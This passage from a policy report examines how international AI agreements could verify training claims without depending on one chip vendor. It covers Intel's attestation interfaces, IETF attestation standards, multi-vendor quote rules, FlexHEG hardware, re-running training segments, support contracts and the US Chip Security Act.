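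## Can technical design reduce the dependence?

Good design can make one vendor's feature easier to replace with another's, and some checks need no special feature. But any remedy that keeps remote attestation needs a company to build suitable hardware and vouch for it. Shared interfaces and formats are inexpensive and already exist, but they remove little of the dependence. Hardware built for verification could remove more, but no working prototype exists yet.

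### An interface that did not need SGX

Linux developers discussed the possible end of SGX on servers four years before Intel announced it. In July 2022 Kuppuswamy proposed a way for a program in a TDX trust domain to request a quote, which an SGX enclave would sign. On 24 August Dave Hansen, a Linux maintainer, asked whether the interface would still work with an attestation method that did not involve SGX if Intel "tires of SGX and zaps it from server CPUs". The question was hypothetical, and Hansen stressed that he was not speaking for Intel.

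Kuppuswamy replied that it would. The program would submit a report and its length and receive a signed quote and its length, regardless of what signed the quote.

Another weakness of the proposal was that it worked only for TDX. AMD already had its own interface for SEV-SNP, and Arm and RISC-V chips seemed likely to bring more. In *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.7'*, Torvalds instead accepted a shared interface called configfs-tsm, with an explanation by Dan Williams of Intel. AMD's old interface continued to work, but Intel's quotes became available only through the shared one.

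A program uses configfs-tsm by writing and reading files. The training-log program would write up to 64 bytes to one file, which is enough for a hash of the nonce, the verdict and the log's fingerprint. The kernel would pass these bytes to whichever supported TEE the machine has. The program would then read the signed evidence from a second file and the name of the evidence's format from a third. The same program could therefore request evidence on an Intel or an AMD server.

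The evidence still comes in each vendor's own format. Williams wrote that vendors would ideally share a format, but that work on a standard seemed unlikely to finish soon. The interface could support a common format if one is developed.

Intel's move to DICE-based quotes is a good test of this design. Kuppuswamy expected quotes to grow from under 8 kilobytes to about 100, but programs could keep using the same files. Verifiers still have to handle the new format, which they can recognise because the quote is larger than 8 kilobytes, according to the Linux kernel's interface documentation, *configfs tsm report*.

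By July 2026 Intel was working on what Hansen had described as a hypothetical. That month Fang told the Linux developers that Intel was using a component called S3M as part of its plan for attestation "without using SGX". According to Hansen, S3M is a microcontroller, separate from the processor's cores, that exchanges data through a window only about four bytes wide. Intel wanted to hide such details inside the TDX module, so that even a change of cryptography would look like a routine module update.

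Christopherson objected that this would put more code into a TCB that was supposed to be minimal. He also doubted that old software would keep working unmodified when the underlying cryptography changed. His first objection matters a great deal to a verifier, which has to trust everything in the module even if the interface is simple.

The interface also needs a working TEE behind it. If Intel dropped TDX without a successor, the training-log program could still make its request on a new Intel server, but it would get no quote.

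### Common roles and formats

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The document is informational, so nobody has to follow it. Its five authors included employees of Intel, Microsoft and Huawei, which suggests that American and Chinese companies can at least agree on terms.

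RFC 9334 uses "verifier" more narrowly than most writing on AI agreements does. Its verifier only assesses the evidence, and a separate "relying party" decides what to do about the result.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the training-log example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The developer's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever compiles the agreed source code |
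| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values and a written policy | A technical body that both sides accept |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The other government |

With these roles, the parties could write an agreement that names tasks instead of companies, and could replace whoever performs a task without renegotiating the rest. The dependence on Intel lies in the endorser role. Under EPID, Intel was both endorser and verifier. DCAP let other organisations take over as verifier, but Intel remained the endorser because only the manufacturer can say which keys belong to its genuine chips. A chip from another company would need another endorser, and the parties would have to decide whether to trust that endorser.

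*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2023), an IETF working draft, proposes a common format for the verifier's conclusions. The verifier scores each aspect of a machine's trustworthiness from −128 to 127, and the score places that aspect in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (untrustworthy) or none (the verifier makes no claim). A relying party could then apply one policy to machines from many vendors without having to interpret each vendor's evidence.

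The drawback of this simplicity is that two machines can get the same result for different reasons. Suppose one verifier uses Intel's newest patch data and another uses year-old data. Both might return an "affirming" result, although the machine checked by the second has a flaw that Intel disclosed months ago. Even if both verifiers apply the same policy, one machine's processor might detect that someone has physically restored old memory contents, while the other's might not.

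The draft states that relying parties need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent, and recommends that they require evidence of which type a machine has. Evidence from a TEE like SGX must identify the developer of the protected program, but this is optional for a TEE like TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. An agreement's rule of accepting only programs signed by a particular organisation might therefore be impossible to apply after a move from SGX to TDX.

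TRACE, a newer specification, combines several such standards into one signed record for AI systems. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took it over in August 2026 from OPAQUE, which had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Under neutral governance, no single company can end or redirect the specification, although each can still decide what to put in its chips.

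*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a preview from June, describes a record that can include the AI model's identity, a hash of its weights, the type of TEE, the measurement of the software and the policy in force. The weights hash could help a verifier check that a developer deployed the same model it had submitted for evaluation. But TRACE is meant for deployed AI agents. The sample record describes a payment-processing agent and counts its tool calls, and it has no field for the total compute of a training run.

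The preview supports TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, but not SGX. It describes each field as independently verifiable, with no need to contact the record's issuer. But the sample record, which comes from an AMD machine, points to AMD's server for data about the hardware. A verifier can store that data in advance but must first get it from AMD.

### One vendor's quote or two?

If the parties accept quotes from several vendors, they have to decide how many a developer must provide. If one quote from any vendor is enough, the scheme can keep running after another vendor withdraws its feature, but a dishonest developer can choose whichever vendor's TEE it can break. Requiring quotes from every vendor makes cheating harder, but then any vendor can end the scheme by withdrawing its feature.

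Suppose that vendor A has a 30% chance of withdrawing its feature during the agreement, and that the developer has a 10% chance of learning to forge A's quotes. For vendor B, both chances are 20%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the events are independent. If either vendor's quote is enough,

chance of losing the scheme = 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

chance of forgery = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

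If the developer must provide both quotes,

chance of losing the scheme = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

chance of forgery = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

| Rule | Withdrawals end the scheme | The developer can forge what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A only | 30% | 10% |
| Vendor B only | 20% | 20% |
| Either vendor | 6% | 28% |
| Both vendors | 44% | 2% |

With the either-vendor rule, the scheme is at best as secure as the weaker vendor's TEE. Here it is less secure than vendor B alone, because the developer can exploit a flaw in either TEE and nobody knows in advance which one will fail.

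A third vendor makes a better compromise possible. If each of three vendors has a 20% chance of withdrawing and a 10% chance of being open to forgery, a scheme that requires quotes from any two of them has a 10.4% chance of being lost to withdrawals and a 2.8% chance of being open to forgery, compared with 20% and 10% for a scheme that relies on one vendor. For a small program on a main processor, the three could be Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose Vera processor has its own TEE.

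With only two vendors, the parties could require both quotes while both features are available and accept one after a withdrawal. In the example, the chance of losing the scheme would be 6%. The chance of forgery would be 2% at first and rise to 10% or 20% if a vendor withdrew. The agreement should tie the change to the vendor's published end of support. Otherwise, a developer that had learned to forge A's quotes could claim it could not buy B's machines.

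Real vendors are not fully independent. If few customers want a feature, several vendors may drop it. One type of attack may also work on several vendors' products, particularly a physical attack on memory modules, which their servers have in common. Adding a 5% chance of a flaw that breaks both A and B raises the chance of forgery under the both-vendors rule from 2% to about 7%.

Using two vendors would add little burden for the training-log program. The developer would run the program on an Intel server and an AMD server, and the verifier would check that the two verdicts match. The parties would have to maintain two sets of expected measurements and two patch policies. Genuine quotes from both servers would still not show that the log was true.

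Requiring two vendors is much less practical for the AI chips used for training. A developer would have to repeat the run on another company's chips, which would roughly double the cost of training, and small differences in rounding would make the two models diverge.

A second vendor also helps only with the part that it can replace. A double-blind evaluation like the two pilots, for example, could use an AMD or an Intel processor but would still need an NVIDIA GPU. If the chance of losing both processors' TEEs is 6% and the chance of losing the GPU's is 20%, the chance of losing the evaluation is

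1 − (0.94 × 0.8) ≈ 25%

Most of that risk comes from the GPU, so a third processor vendor would hardly reduce it.

### Open designs for the root of trust

A chip's root of trust usually starts first, holds a secret key and measures the next piece of software before letting it run. Vendors have traditionally kept the root of trust's design secret. Fang told the Linux developers that a public document about Intel's S3M had once existed but "was removed for some reason".

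Two projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, publish their designs for security hardware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block of circuitry that a company can build into its own data-centre chips. OpenTitan, led by Google and the non-profit lowRISC, can also serve as a separate security chip, and manufacturers have already produced it. Ansari reports that James Petrie and colleagues recommend either design for the secure processor in FlexHEG, their proposed hardware for AI verification, because outsiders could then audit the processor.

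An open design reduces dependence because another company can make the component if the first manufacturer stops. The new manufacturer could use the same published circuit and firmware, so verifiers would need to make fewer changes to their software. Governments could also review the design before agreeing to rely on it.

Even with a published design, verifiers would still need evidence that the chip in the server matches it. This evidence is much harder to get for a modern root of trust than for Kütt and Glaser's 6502 processor, because the root of trust sits inside a far more complex chip. Laboratories could destructively examine a random sample of chips, but this would be slow and expensive. The manufacturer also has to certify each chip's key, so it remains the endorser even when it has published everything else.

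Caliptra, a root of trust, could help replace the part of SGX that identifies a machine and signs evidence. But a root of trust does not protect a program's memory, so the training-log program would also need a TEE to keep the developer from changing its total while it runs. An AI company cannot add Caliptra to a chip it has already bought, so the chip vendor still decides whether to include it.

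### Hardware built for verification

The parties could instead commission hardware whose main purpose is verification. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the most ambitious proposal of this kind, would put an AI chip and a secure processor inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. According to Ansari, the secure processor would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign a statement of what the chip had done. By accounting for all of the chip's compute, it could also support claims that the chip did not do a certain kind of work. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable itself.

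This would fill the largest gap in the training-log example, because the secure processors would sign the log entries themselves and the developer could not simply write a false log. Governments could also update the rules the device applies without waiting for a new AI chip.

Ansari rates FlexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor. The design also concentrates risk, because an attacker who breaks the secure processor defeats every check that relies on it.

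Another of Petrie's designs would spread the protection across the AI chip by adding thousands of small security blocks. Each block would count down an allowance as the chip works and stop part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The circuits would therefore cost little to make, but the vendor would have to redesign its chip around them, which makes this proposal even more dependent on the vendor than FlexHEG is.

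The cheapest option is to adapt counters that AI chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He suggests using the counters first for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing protected enclosures for international agreements.

A device placed outside the AI chip requires less cooperation from the vendor but provides less information. An enclosure can monitor everything that enters and leaves a chip, but its makers need detailed knowledge of the chip's connections. A network tap cannot detect work that stays inside the server, and a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Verifiers could own taps and meters and replace them on their own schedule, as the IAEA does with its cameras.

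The cost per device depends heavily on how many the parties need. Suppose that designing a secure enclosure costs $100 million and making each one costs $1,000. Ten thousand enclosures would cost $11,000 each, but a million would cost $1,100 each. A single agreement covering a few data centres might be too small a market, and the governments would then have to pay for the development. They would also have to pay again when AI chips changed size, power needs or connections. They would therefore still have to follow the vendors' product plans, even if they no longer relied on a vendor's security feature.

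### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can check training records by rerunning randomly chosen segments of the training. This requires no TEE, protected counter or other special hardware feature. Ansari traces the idea to a method called proof of learning.

Under an AI agreement, the procedure could work like this:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and immediately sends the verifier a hash of each copy and of the data for the next stretch.
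2. After the run, the verifier chooses some stretches at random.
3. The developer loads the saved copies and data for those stretches onto a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The hashes commit the developer to all its records before the verifier chooses which stretches to check. If the developer could wait until it knew the choice, it could prepare honest records for those stretches and invent the rest.

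Checks take less compute when the stretches are shorter. If the parties divide the 29-day run on ten thousand chips into 1,000 stretches, each takes about 42 minutes, and repeating 50 of them would use 5% of the original compute, or 500 chips for 29 days. With 10,000 stretches, repeating 50 would use 0.5%, and the chance of finding false records would be almost the same if the same share of records were false. However, the developer would have to store more copies of the model. Ten thousand copies of a 140-gigabyte model would take 1.4 petabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training exactly would multiply that several times.

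Repeating randomly chosen stretches of training works well against widespread falsification but can easily miss a single large lie. A developer could hide weeks of extra training between two saved copies of the model and report it as 42 minutes of work. If the verifier repeated 50 of 1,000 stretches at random, it would have only a 5% chance of including that one. The verifier should therefore also repeat the stretches in which the model changed or improved the most, because that much hidden training would probably stand out. A rule against certain training data would be harder to check, since a short, unremarkable stretch might be enough to break it.

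The results will also rarely match exactly, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences grow as training continues. The verifier has to allow a margin of error, and a developer may be able to hide small changes within it. Ansari notes that Yonadav Shavit, who adapted the method for regulation, left provably secure and efficient versions to future work. Shavit also considered zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, too inefficient for training on this scale.

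Re-running training reduces dependence on vendors more than the other remedies that examine the training itself. The verifier's cluster needs chips that behave like the developer's, but they can be ordinary ones. If the agreement required each developer to contribute a few hundred chips from every new generation, the verifier would not have to buy them and could keep them after the vendor stopped selling them.

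The parties would lose much of the privacy and convenience of remote attestation. The cluster would hold a developer's weights and training data, so both sides would have to control who entered the building and what left it. They would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the cluster's own chips. A government that refused to let the weights leave its territory would probably want the cluster there too, and would then have to admit the other side's inspectors to guard it.

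## Can contracts, purchasing or law keep a feature available?

The parties to an AI agreement could pay a chip company to keep a feature, or a government could require it by law. A contract could probably have kept a small SGX-based scheme running beyond Intel's normal support if it covered security fixes and certificates as well as chips. The main US bill on chip security would not have helped, because it excludes CPUs and lets officials accept audits in place of any function in the chip.

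### Notice of a discontinued part

Warships and power stations stay in service for decades, while a chip company may make a part for only a few years. The US Defense Department's guidebook on this problem, SD-22, advises managers to look for parts at risk before the manufacturer announces anything. They can then buy enough of the old part to last, find a substitute or another manufacturer, or redesign the equipment. Redesign usually costs by far the most, so early warning can save a lot of money.

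The electronics industry also has a standard for giving notice that a product will be discontinued, J-STD-048. It allows customers at least six months to place final orders and at least a year to receive the last shipment. Intel allowed only 102 days for final orders of its Xeon 6979P, less than the six-month minimum.

However, the standard applies when a company discontinues a product. Leaving a feature out of the next product doesn't count, so parties who relied on the standard might have received no notice when client chips lost SGX. They would need a contract that requires notice when a feature is dropped, for example by obliging Intel to say two years in advance if a new Xeon generation will lack SGX.

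### Buying enough servers to last

In a last-time purchase, a customer buys all the parts it expects to need before production stops. Suppose that an agreement needs 20 servers to run the training-log program for ten years, and that 5% of the remaining servers fail each year. To have 20 left on average, the parties should buy

servers needed ÷ (1 − failure rate)^years = 20 ÷ 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 34

With 34 servers, they would still have about a 40% chance of ending up with fewer than 20. Buying 42 would reduce that chance to about 4%. At an assumed $20,000 each, 42 servers would cost $840,000, far less than the $13.9 million it would cost to rent the chips for the earlier training run.

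The parties should buy whole servers rather than spare processors, and register every server while Intel's service is still running, because a new server or a new processor needs a certificate from Intel.

If the developer stores the spares, its engineers have years to open them and try to extract their keys. Sealed storage under joint control would reduce that risk, but a government that agreed to it would accept some of the physical inspection that attestation was supposed to avoid.

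A last-time purchase would therefore have supplied the hardware for an SGX-based scheme fairly cheaply, but the scheme would still stop receiving security fixes and fresh attestation collateral when Intel's support ends in the early 2030s.

### Paying for support after it ends

The US Navy paid for this kind of support when it was slow to replace Windows XP. Microsoft ended general support for XP in April 2014, and in June 2015 the Navy agreed to pay Microsoft $9.1 million for continued security updates to XP and some other old products. About 100,000 Navy workstations depended on the old software, so the price was roughly $91 per workstation. Options in the contract could have extended it into 2017 and raised the total to about $31 million.

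Microsoft could sell this support because it still had the source code, the signing keys, engineers who knew the product, and other customers who wanted the same fixes. Intel has the equivalent for SGX and already offers extended servicing for some chips, so a similar contract is realistic.

The cost per machine would be much higher with only 42 servers. Intel has not published what SGX support costs. If we assume it would spend $5 million a year looking for flaws and writing and testing fixes, and no other customer shared the cost, the parties would pay about $119,000 per server per year. Governments could afford several times as much for an agreement they cared about.

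Vendors do make long commitments when enough customers want them. NXP, which sells chips to carmakers among others, promises to supply many of its products for at least 10 or 15 years. But a promise to supply a chip is not enough for attestation. A useful contract with Intel would also cover:

- fixes for the processor, its microcode and the quoting enclave
- new collateral, and new certificates after each fix
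- permission for a named international body to use that collateral
- a final set of collateral with a long expiry date, which Intel would sign before it stopped.

Even a good contract might not keep a feature available. If Intel broke it, a court might order the company to pay damages, but money cannot replace a missing attestation quote. The US government could also prohibit Intel from serving a foreign verifier. Still, paid support is the commercial remedy most likely to have saved an SGX-based scheme.

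### Leaving designs or keys with a third party

Customers who worry that a software supplier will fail sometimes ask for escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases the code to the customer after an agreed event, usually bankruptcy. Intel could end SGX without going bankrupt, so the contract would also have to require release if Intel withdrew the feature.

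Putting source code in escrow would not be enough, because SGX processors accept new microcode only with Intel's signature. The escrow would also need Intel's signing keys, and the most useful keys are also the most dangerous to release. Anyone with the microcode key could write altered microcode for every processor of that type, including those in banks and hospitals. The key that certifies machines would let its holder certify a fake one and forge its quotes.

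The key for signing patch data is less dangerous but also less useful. A trustee could use it to issue fresh collateral after Intel stopped, but the parties could get almost the same result by agreeing to ignore the old collateral's expiry date.

An escrow arrangement could split Intel's microcode signing key among, for instance, five trustees, so that signing an update would require any three of them. That would make it harder for one government to misuse the key. But to write a fix, the trustees would also need Intel's confidential designs, its test equipment and people who understood both. So escrow probably would not have saved an SGX-based scheme, and Intel would have had good reason to refuse it.

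### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

A law could bind a company that has no commercial reason to sign such a contract. The closest example is the US Chip Security Act, a bill meant to detect the smuggling of AI chips. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but its supporters had removed a major obstacle the day before.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last congressional leader whose approval the bills' supporters needed. He had not previously signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and leaders expected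 to release the text of this one within days.

The Chip Security Act had been moving towards this bill for months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March, and in July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Sen. Banks's office, said the Senate's defence bill would include it. Interest grew again after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November over an affair that raised national security concerns. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the scandal to the new push in Congress.

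Only the Chip Security Act deals with checks on chips after export. The other two bills restrict sales. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would stop companies from selling chips in the same class as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

### What the bill would require

The final wording could differ from the versions already public. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a detailed text proposed in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

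| Mechanism | Does the chip need a special function? |
|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories where the chips are | No |
| Regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips | No |
| Location checks, in which the chip answers a trusted server | Yes, in software or firmware |
| Another method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" | Depends on the method |

The bill uses "attestations" to mean statements signed by a company official, not remote attestation by a TEE.

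Huizenga's text is a poor tool for preserving features. The first year's rules must use techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law, so they depend on what vendors have built by then. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical hardware changes. It exempts central processors and does not apply to chips inside the United States.

The bill would therefore have done nothing for SGX or TDX. It also would not help another country check an American developer whose data centres are in the United States.

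The bill has become less demanding with each version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described layperson, compares the March text with the original from May 2025. The deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. Commerce now has two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, and may then take two more to require them. If the bill becomes law this December, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide never to require them.

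The June text is weaker still in one respect. In the passage Rehman quotes, the March version required the final rule to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text changed "includes" to "may include", so the final rule could leave that requirement out.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more officials, at a total cost to the government of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes what chip companies would spend on developing the mechanisms. The office did not have to estimate that spending because federal rules on unfunded mandates do not count the conditions of an export licence.

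### How NVIDIA and the industry responded

NVIDIA has said publicly that GPUs should not have kill switches or hidden backdoors and that its chips have neither. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks based on signal delay need neither. But NVIDIA's underlying worry is that foreign customers will lose trust in its chips and buy elsewhere, which is plausible even if those customers are wrong about the technology.

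The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, went further in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, recalled NVIDIA's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this." His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

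The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already work on the H100. The trade associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it. The fund objects that nobody can validate it at that scale without first deploying it. The evidence on feasibility favours the bill's supporters, although a prototype does not show that the checks would withstand smugglers with money and time.

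Since December 2025, NVIDIA has also offered customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring their chips across data centres. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool that chip owners choose to install provides weaker evidence than one they cannot switch off.

Foster wants a stricter law. In an earlier interview with Reuters, he proposed rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. That would come much closer both to requiring a permanent function in the chip and to the kill switch that NVIDIA opposes.

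### Should a law name a product, a function or a result?

A law that named SGX could have required Intel to keep it in every Xeon. Intel would then have complied by including the redesigned SGX, despite its weaker memory protection. The law would also have made it harder for Intel to replace SGX with something better.

A law could instead require a function, such as the ability to prove to an outsider which program a processor is running. Intel could meet the requirement with TDX after it drops SGX. The verifier would keep remote attestation but would have to inspect a whole operating system, because the law would not limit how much code the parties must trust.

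A performance standard could cover that too. It might require that an outsider can check a program without trusting more than 50,000 lines of other code, and that the check withstands an attacker who has the machine and $1 million to spend. Current Intel servers would fail the second requirement, because TEE.fail, the attack that recorded data on its way to memory, used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to build. A government that adopted such a standard would have to delay it, weaken it or ban the sale of existing servers.

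The Chip Security Act is closest to a performance standard, but it sets no numerical requirements. This is sensible for catching smugglers, since Commerce can switch to audits if a technical method fails. It offers little to a verifier who needs a particular function, because a vendor can comply without providing that function. An AI agreement would do better to require a specific function and set a few measurable conditions: how much code the parties must trust, which attacks the function must resist, and for how many years the vendor must supply fixes and certificates.

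Even then, the verifier would depend on politics as well as on the vendor. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without them. Commerce only has to give Congress 30 days' notice, much less than Intel gave its SGX customers.

### The US government as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy just under 10% of Intel: 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme that funds the making of military chips and is unrelated to SGX enclaves.

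The government's stake in Intel gives it few formal powers. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special rights to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's share of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. None of these terms lets the government decide what goes into a processor. Intel announced the end of SGX 14 months after the deal, and there is no public sign that the government objected.

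Informal influence could matter more. The US government buys from Intel, subsidises it and grants its export licences, so Intel would probably listen if officials asked it to maintain a feature for an AI agreement. An American verifier might therefore consider an Intel feature safer to rely on than one from a company with no such ties.

A Chinese verifier would have reason to think the opposite. A government that could persuade Intel to keep a feature could also press it to certify a fake machine, or to stop sending collateral during a dispute. China would have to consider these possibilities even if Intel had never agreed to either. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in H20 chips, even though the US government is not an NVIDIA shareholder. A government stake gives another reason for suspicion. Requiring a second quote from a vendor in another country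 would address this better than any promise from Washington.

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and would also write the rules under the Chip Security Act. It might therefore have a financial interest in rules that suit Intel. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) describes Senate proposals for an oversight board and briefings on equity investments, but these concern the Pentagon's stakes and would probably not cover the stake in Intel.

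### The case against forced support

Chip companies can reasonably object to a duty to maintain a feature. Every old design needs engineers who understand it, machines to test it on and a response whenever researchers report a flaw. Those engineers could otherwise improve a newer product that more people use. If the law required the feature in every chip, all customers would help pay for something that perhaps a few dozen servers needed.

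Forced support could also leave customers less secure. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so companies built in a deliberately weak mode. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak mode for compatibility. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers and web servers into using the weak mode. This shows how a feature that exists for legal reasons can outlast its purpose and endanger people who never wanted it, although the export rules did not require anyone to support the weak mode for those 15 years.

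A legal duty to keep SGX could do similar harm if it prevented Intel from disabling SGX after a serious attack. A verifier might also trust SGX too much because the law still required Intel to keep it.

A narrower duty, to support machines already sold, would avoid much of this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main rules are due to apply from December 2027, will require makers of most digital products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It does not specify which features their next products must include. A similar rule for attestation could require vendors to supply fixes and certificates for existing machines for a period stated at the time of sale. The vendor could leave the feature switched off for customers the rule did not cover, and could withdraw it early if it disclosed a flaw it could not fix.
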